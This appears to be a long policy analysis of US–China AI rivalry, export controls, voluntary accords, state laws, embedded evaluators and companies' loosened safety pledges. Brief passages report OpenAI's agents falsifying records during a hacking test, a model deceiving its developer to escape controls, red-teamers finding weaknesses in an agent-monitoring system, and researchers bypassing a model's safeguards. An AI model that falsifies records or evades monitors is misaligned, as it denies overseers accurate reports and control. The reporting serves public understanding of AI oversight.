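Nobody has measured *a* for China's developers. The FBI and two other American agencies said on 8 September that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to The Straits Times. That figure doesn't measure how much of the developers' progress came from copying. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone, as The Decoder reports. So *a* is probably well above zero, at least for the best Chinese laboratories.

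A shortage of imported chips, by contrast, slows Chinese developers whatever American companies do. If it held them to three quarters of their normal speed, an American industry at half speed would again take 32 months to lose an eight-month lead. If the shortage cut Chinese developers to half speed too, they would never close the gap. Until November, Chinese companies could partly avoid a shortage by renting chips abroad. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said this made some of the controls pointless.

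### How large the lead is

In May, the US government estimated that DeepSeek's latest model trailed the best American ones by eight months, according to The Standard. Trump has since said that China is about a year behind, the news site Arab 48 reported in November. Most measurements are lower. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The British AISI estimated four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

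*中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (HeadTopics, 2026) summarises the newest estimate, by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. For each major open model, he looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score, and found that the open models were mostly two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. However, a gap measured this way is smallest at release and grows until the next open model appears. By 3 December, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, against 337 for Kimi.

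These studies compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. They may also understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private tests, for which developers can't prepare their models. American companies also have unreleased models that outside studies don't count.

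The gap in hacking skill was wider still. In the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on an exercise in exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while Kimi averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi in none. Testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weakness, which would make sense if American companies' filters leave few hacking answers to copy. If a slowdown is meant to delay dangerous abilities, this gap matters more than a general ranking.

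However, China may be moving faster than the simple calculation assumes. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half in about a year, which is consistent with Chinese developers progressing about 20% faster than American ones. The table shows how long a lead would last if American companies slowed to half speed.

| American lead | Rival at normal speed | Rival at three-quarters speed, because of distillation or chip shortages | Rival 20% faster than normal |
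|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 11 months |

With a four-month lead, American companies could spend only four extra months on safety before a rival moving at normal speed caught up. They could spend eight if the rival moved at three-quarters speed because half of its progress came from copying them. Neither is close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Getting that much time would require a longer lead, an agreement with China, or a willingness to fall behind for a while.

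Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks falling behind might be less dangerous than Amodei claims. To turn a better model into drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and it may lead in some uses of AI while trailing in others. He accepts that a specific gap could be serious, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair. The United States could therefore slow down for longer than the table allows in areas where being second does little harm, but it would have to keep its cyber defences up to date. Slowing only some areas is difficult with general-purpose models, because the same training can improve hacking, defence and AI research at once.

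### Chips and distillation as obstacles to a deal

Bessent agrees with Amodei on keeping the chip controls but not on slowing down. On 15 September he told Congress that denying other countries advanced chips was "very important" and called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak. Five days later, in New York, he proposed the incident line to He Lifeng. The negotiators kept export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

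Beijing has objected to the controls for years. In January 2025, before Trump returned to office, Guo said the United States was misusing them to "maliciously suppress" China, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. In April 2026 he called the complaints about Chinese copying "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The Commerce Ministry responded to the September accusations by saying that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly. Companies do commonly distil their own models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about taking a competitor's outputs without permission, which the ministry's answer doesn't address.

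American policy has not been consistent either. Around the May summit, the Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. But the department's rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks.

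In November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US government moved to stop data centres in other countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Ámbito's *Desde China, Donald Trump rechazó regular la IA*. The move targeted the rentals that Patel had described. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a test of a fragile détente.

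### Do the controls help or hurt?

Supporters can argue that the controls give Beijing a reason to bargain. China wants the chips, so Washington could offer them in exchange for limits on dangerous development. The controls also prolong the American lead, which gives negotiators more time. They have not stopped diplomacy so far. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident line with strict controls in place, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety days after Washington moved against remote access to chips.

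However, a restriction works as a bargaining chip only if the government that imposed it might lift it. Bessent left export controls out of the New York talks, and Amodei wants to keep them while asking China to accept limits. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted in July that Washington would not compromise on export controls and that the September talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times. He was right about the controls, but "toothless" is a harsh description of an incident line that might prevent a military misunderstanding.

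An offer to sell Chinese companies more American chips may also lose bargaining value if those companies continue to need fewer of them. Chinese-made AI chips already accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Moonshot built its own system for using chips efficiently because it didn't have enough of them.

The argument about trust applies most strongly to a slowdown. Beijing can accept an incident line without trusting Washington very much, because a false or missing warning would leave it no worse off. To hold back its developers, it would have to believe that the United States was doing the same and would not use the pause to increase its lead. Export controls make that harder to believe. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage, they might act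 against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before it was too late.

Yet lifting the controls would not create trust on its own. Chris McGuire has written that China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety is low, The Standard reports. If he is right, Washington could allow the chip sales in return for a promise that Beijing later ignored. Washington could not take the chips back, while a developer could restart a paused training run within days. It could limit this risk by allowing sales in small batches, each after China had kept a commitment that outsiders could check. The evidence so far suggests that the controls are compatible with modest agreements, but are unlikely to help produce a slowdown unless the United States is willing to lift them in exchange for concessions.

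## What do companies already owe governments at home?

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two governments, but companies would have to carry out most of it. Each government would need a way to make its own developers test a model, report an incident or hold back a release.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

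IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control in the one-page text. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

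The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it should reach internal tests like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

The outside audit is a limited check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The findings go to the board, and the company has no duty to publish them or send them to the government, so the public might never learn that a company failed its audit.

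The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article also reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The promises might have some legal force because the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls fell short, because the accord sets no standard for them.

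The signatories will meet regularly to write standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Until then, someone has to check that the companies keep their promises. When the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November, the administration had not explained how it would check.

### Government access before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, tells security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The developer of a model that qualifies as a "covered frontier model" may give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it. The government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive early access. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that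 the developer decides when to release the model and that the order creates no licence, compulsory test or veto.

Because the tests measure hacking, a model that was poor at it but could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that major developers could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find a danger. It describes a shift in focus from whether models behave as people intend to protecting computer systems from attack.

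The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. It kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that hasn't seen the criteria can't tell whether its next model will qualify. In September the government agreed to produce documents after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for them, but in early November it withheld the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

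### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5, a publicly released model, and Mythos 5, its more restricted counterpart. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

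Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, leaving the next company with nothing to follow.

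OpenAI came next, limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. A programme is voluntary in name only, he writes, when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which he or his family had invested.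 In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare in October, he asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for diplomacy because British testers have depended on such sharing, as they did with Mythos.

The executive order expressly denies that it authorises licensing. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But Anthropic withdrew its models that evening and OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, both without waiting for a court to rule. Conner is therefore right about the practical effect, at least for the largest developers in June and July. They were in one way worse off than under a licensing law, which would normally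 include published criteria and some means of appeal.

### The government's testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine new models for national security risks before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Meta is not on that list. The earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, also gave the government access after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for publishing the results.

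The centre has few resources for this work. The Associated Press reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments. Its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

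The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July showed that the centre can do useful technical work. But a foreign government would struggle to rely on American test results that it can't read and that come from an office whose independence is in doubt.

### State laws

American states have gone further than the federal government in making safeguards compulsory. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

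California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also starts in 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, making Illinois the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*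 (2026).

The fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. A $1 million fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. The laws probably influence companies less through fines than by making them put their safety procedures on record, where journalists, investors and plaintiffs can hold companies to them.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

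Congress could override much of this. A bipartisan draft that circulated in June would have temporarily displaced certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the draft bill Anthropic had promoted would displace so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Embedded evaluators at work

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. The METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

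METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing.

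METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

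Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work or deciding what evaluators may see.

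Staffing is a problem even for METR. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal backing, which METR lacks.

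OpenAI started later and has offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well do so, because the accord requires an independent evaluator but doesn't specify how much access the evaluator must have.

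### What METR could and could not establish

METR's review of Anthropic's latest risk report is a good test of how much outside assessors can find out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the report, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, only five days after Anthropic announced the new access. The review is therefore better evidence about the earlier practice of checking a company's written report than about what embedded evaluators can do.

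Anthropic concluded in a report that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' alignment. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

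METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have discovered this, so METR's confidential access was useful.

Outside review can also change a company's account of itself. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In a separate October exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

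Reviewers have thus been better at finding faults than at certifying that a model is safe. One successful attack can demonstrate a weakness in a monitoring system, but nobody has a test that would show a model has no dangerous aims. METR's agreement with Anthropic also holds only for a short time, because an argument from limited capability weakens as the models improve. The parties to a treaty that relied on outside reviewers would have to pay for frequent reviews and accept judgements of probability instead of a certificate.

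### China's registration system

Chinese developers need official approval before they can offer most chatbots to the public. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that Beijing has turned registration into licensing and now holds a veto over AI products and their output. That description is fair for public services, although the institute uses it to warn against vetting models in the United States.

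A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The developer must also check its training data and show that the model refuses questions it should not answer.

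Little of this measures dangerous ability. A model could answer all the questions acceptably and still be able to run a long attack on a company network. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered a test like OpenAI's. The government's separate *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties.

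Chinese companies sometimes address frontier risks anyway. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filtering training data suits a model with published weights, because users can remove a model's refusals much more easily than they can add the missing knowledge.

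The filtering reduced the share of tasks that the model completed from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had completed only 33%, so the new model was still far more dangerous. Moonshot published the weights in November. The case shows that a Chinese developer will give up some performance for safety, but also that a safeguard can work as intended while the overall risk rises.

### The European Union

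The EU imposes the broadest legal duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that puts such a model on the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

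A common rule of thumb shows what the thresholds mean. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of the model's parameters (its weights) in use at a time and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which just reaches the European threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters at a time and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. It fell below both thresholds although it was among the best open models of its day. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it, so the European rule is harder to escape.

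Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The main Chinese developers were not among the original signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way.

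The Act's duties mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. Mythos was not on general sale, so the Commission had to negotiate for access. It confirmed an agreement in early June, almost two months after Anthropic announced the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### Which duties could support a promise abroad?

Incident reporting is the closest to ready, and the American and Chinese governments need it for the incident line they have agreed to set up. Reports made under China's general rule on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, could supply some of the information.

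| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents, mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm and serious security breaches, including stolen weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | European Commission's AI Office |
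| China's cybersecurity rules | Serious incidents on the operator's own network, whatever the cause | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Chinese regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police |

The American reports go to state officials, who have no part in the incident line. Washington would need a federal reporting duty, or at least an arrangement for states to forward reports immediately. Even a 72-hour deadline is long when agents can break into dozens of servers over a weekend. The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network. If a Chinese company's agents attacked a foreign hospital, the rule might not require the company to tell anyone. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the United States to have compulsory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

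Testing before release could support a narrower promise. The American centre has access to most of the leading American models, the EU requires developers to test their models, and Chinese regulators already decide which services may launch. If the governments agreed on a few tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, each could add them to its existing procedure. Washington and Beijing wouldn't have to show each other their models, but they would have to trust each other's results.

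Both governments have also shown that they can keep a model off the market. They could therefore promise to block models that failed an agreed test, but the American government would rely on export powers that may not survive a challenge in court. Neither could withdraw a model after its developer had published the weights.

Existing rules provide much less basis for a shared slowdown. California requires companies to report on the risks of internal models, and the White House Accord covers training, but neither limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Chinese registration rules and the European Act don't either. If Trump and Xi agreed to a slowdown, Xi could order Chinese companies to comply, while Trump would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

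## Have AI companies kept their earlier promises?

The White House Accord has no penalties, so its value depends on whether its signatories keep their promises. Their record since 2023 is mixed. The leading Western developers have mostly published the safety documents they promised. Companies have shown much less evidence of costly measures such as protecting their model weights against theft. By 2026, several had also weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

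### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers, known as red-teaming, and to have outsiders do the same. They agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also agreed to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

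The commitments had no deadlines. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model that only equalled GPT-4. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

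The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Security for model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because the data company Palantir counts as zero in the first figure and 100% in the second. At least ten companies showed no evidence of any of the three measures assessed, such as a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Some of those companies barely develop models and had few weights to protect, but Google and Amazon, which do develop them, scored only 33%.

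The companies averaged 35% on red-teaming. Their highest average was 92%, for labelling, but half of them made no audio or image models and mostly passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84% on labelling.

The scoring was lenient where the wording was vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The scoring was stricter for Salesforce, which claimed credit for paying outsiders to find flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

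### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. A company that could not stay below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. Companies chose their own thresholds but were to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

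Ten of the 16 companies appear to have met the deadline, judging by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that seems to come from early 2025. One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments days before the French summit. Of these four, only Magic had a framework on METR's list. The deadline probably helped, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025.

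The companies' safety frameworks were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found the promises so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practices of all its competitors would have scored only 54%, because the grading criteria included much that no company was doing.

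Companies also disagreed with their critics about which models needed a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Neither company needed outside approval for its exception.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

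Seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar set of promises, which a government-linked industry alliance released in December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, but Moonshot AI was not among the first signatories. According to the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the companies promised to put someone in charge of safety, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits, and study the risks of agents and robots. The promises included no deadline and no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

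Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. He also thinks Chinese companies have a reason to comply that American ones lack, because their voluntary promises may later become law. The alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and its earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

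There is little public evidence of what the companies did next. The alliance and a state think tank published summaries of 43 common safety practices in July 2025, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found them generic and little help in judging any one company. The organisers had also revised the text, adding a promise to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields" without defining those risks, and removing the mention of agents. Concordia AI counted five new signatories alongside the original 17, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

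### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute published the newest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Sharing information | Preparing for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
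| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

These grades are less objective than Wang and colleagues' scores, because each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute also has its own position, having called for a pause in 2023. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or the steps companies took in the autumn.

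The index is more useful for specific facts. Z.ai and Mistral still had no full safety framework more than a year after their Seoul deadline. The reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Yet seven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answers. Something at xAI may have changed in between, but the company more likely described itself too favourably.

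### Companies that loosened their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, for example, said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

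Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first framework of this kind, required stronger safeguards if a model passed a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned its promise of security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also raised its threshold for automated research. The old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case that the risks were acceptable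 if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials were inconclusive, and newer models appeared before the trials ended. Second, the federal government had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to build some of the later safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national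 security agencies.

Anthropic also feared that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Amodei later called for pacing because of the same problem. But the revision gives other companies and governments a reason to doubt any promise that Anthropic can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

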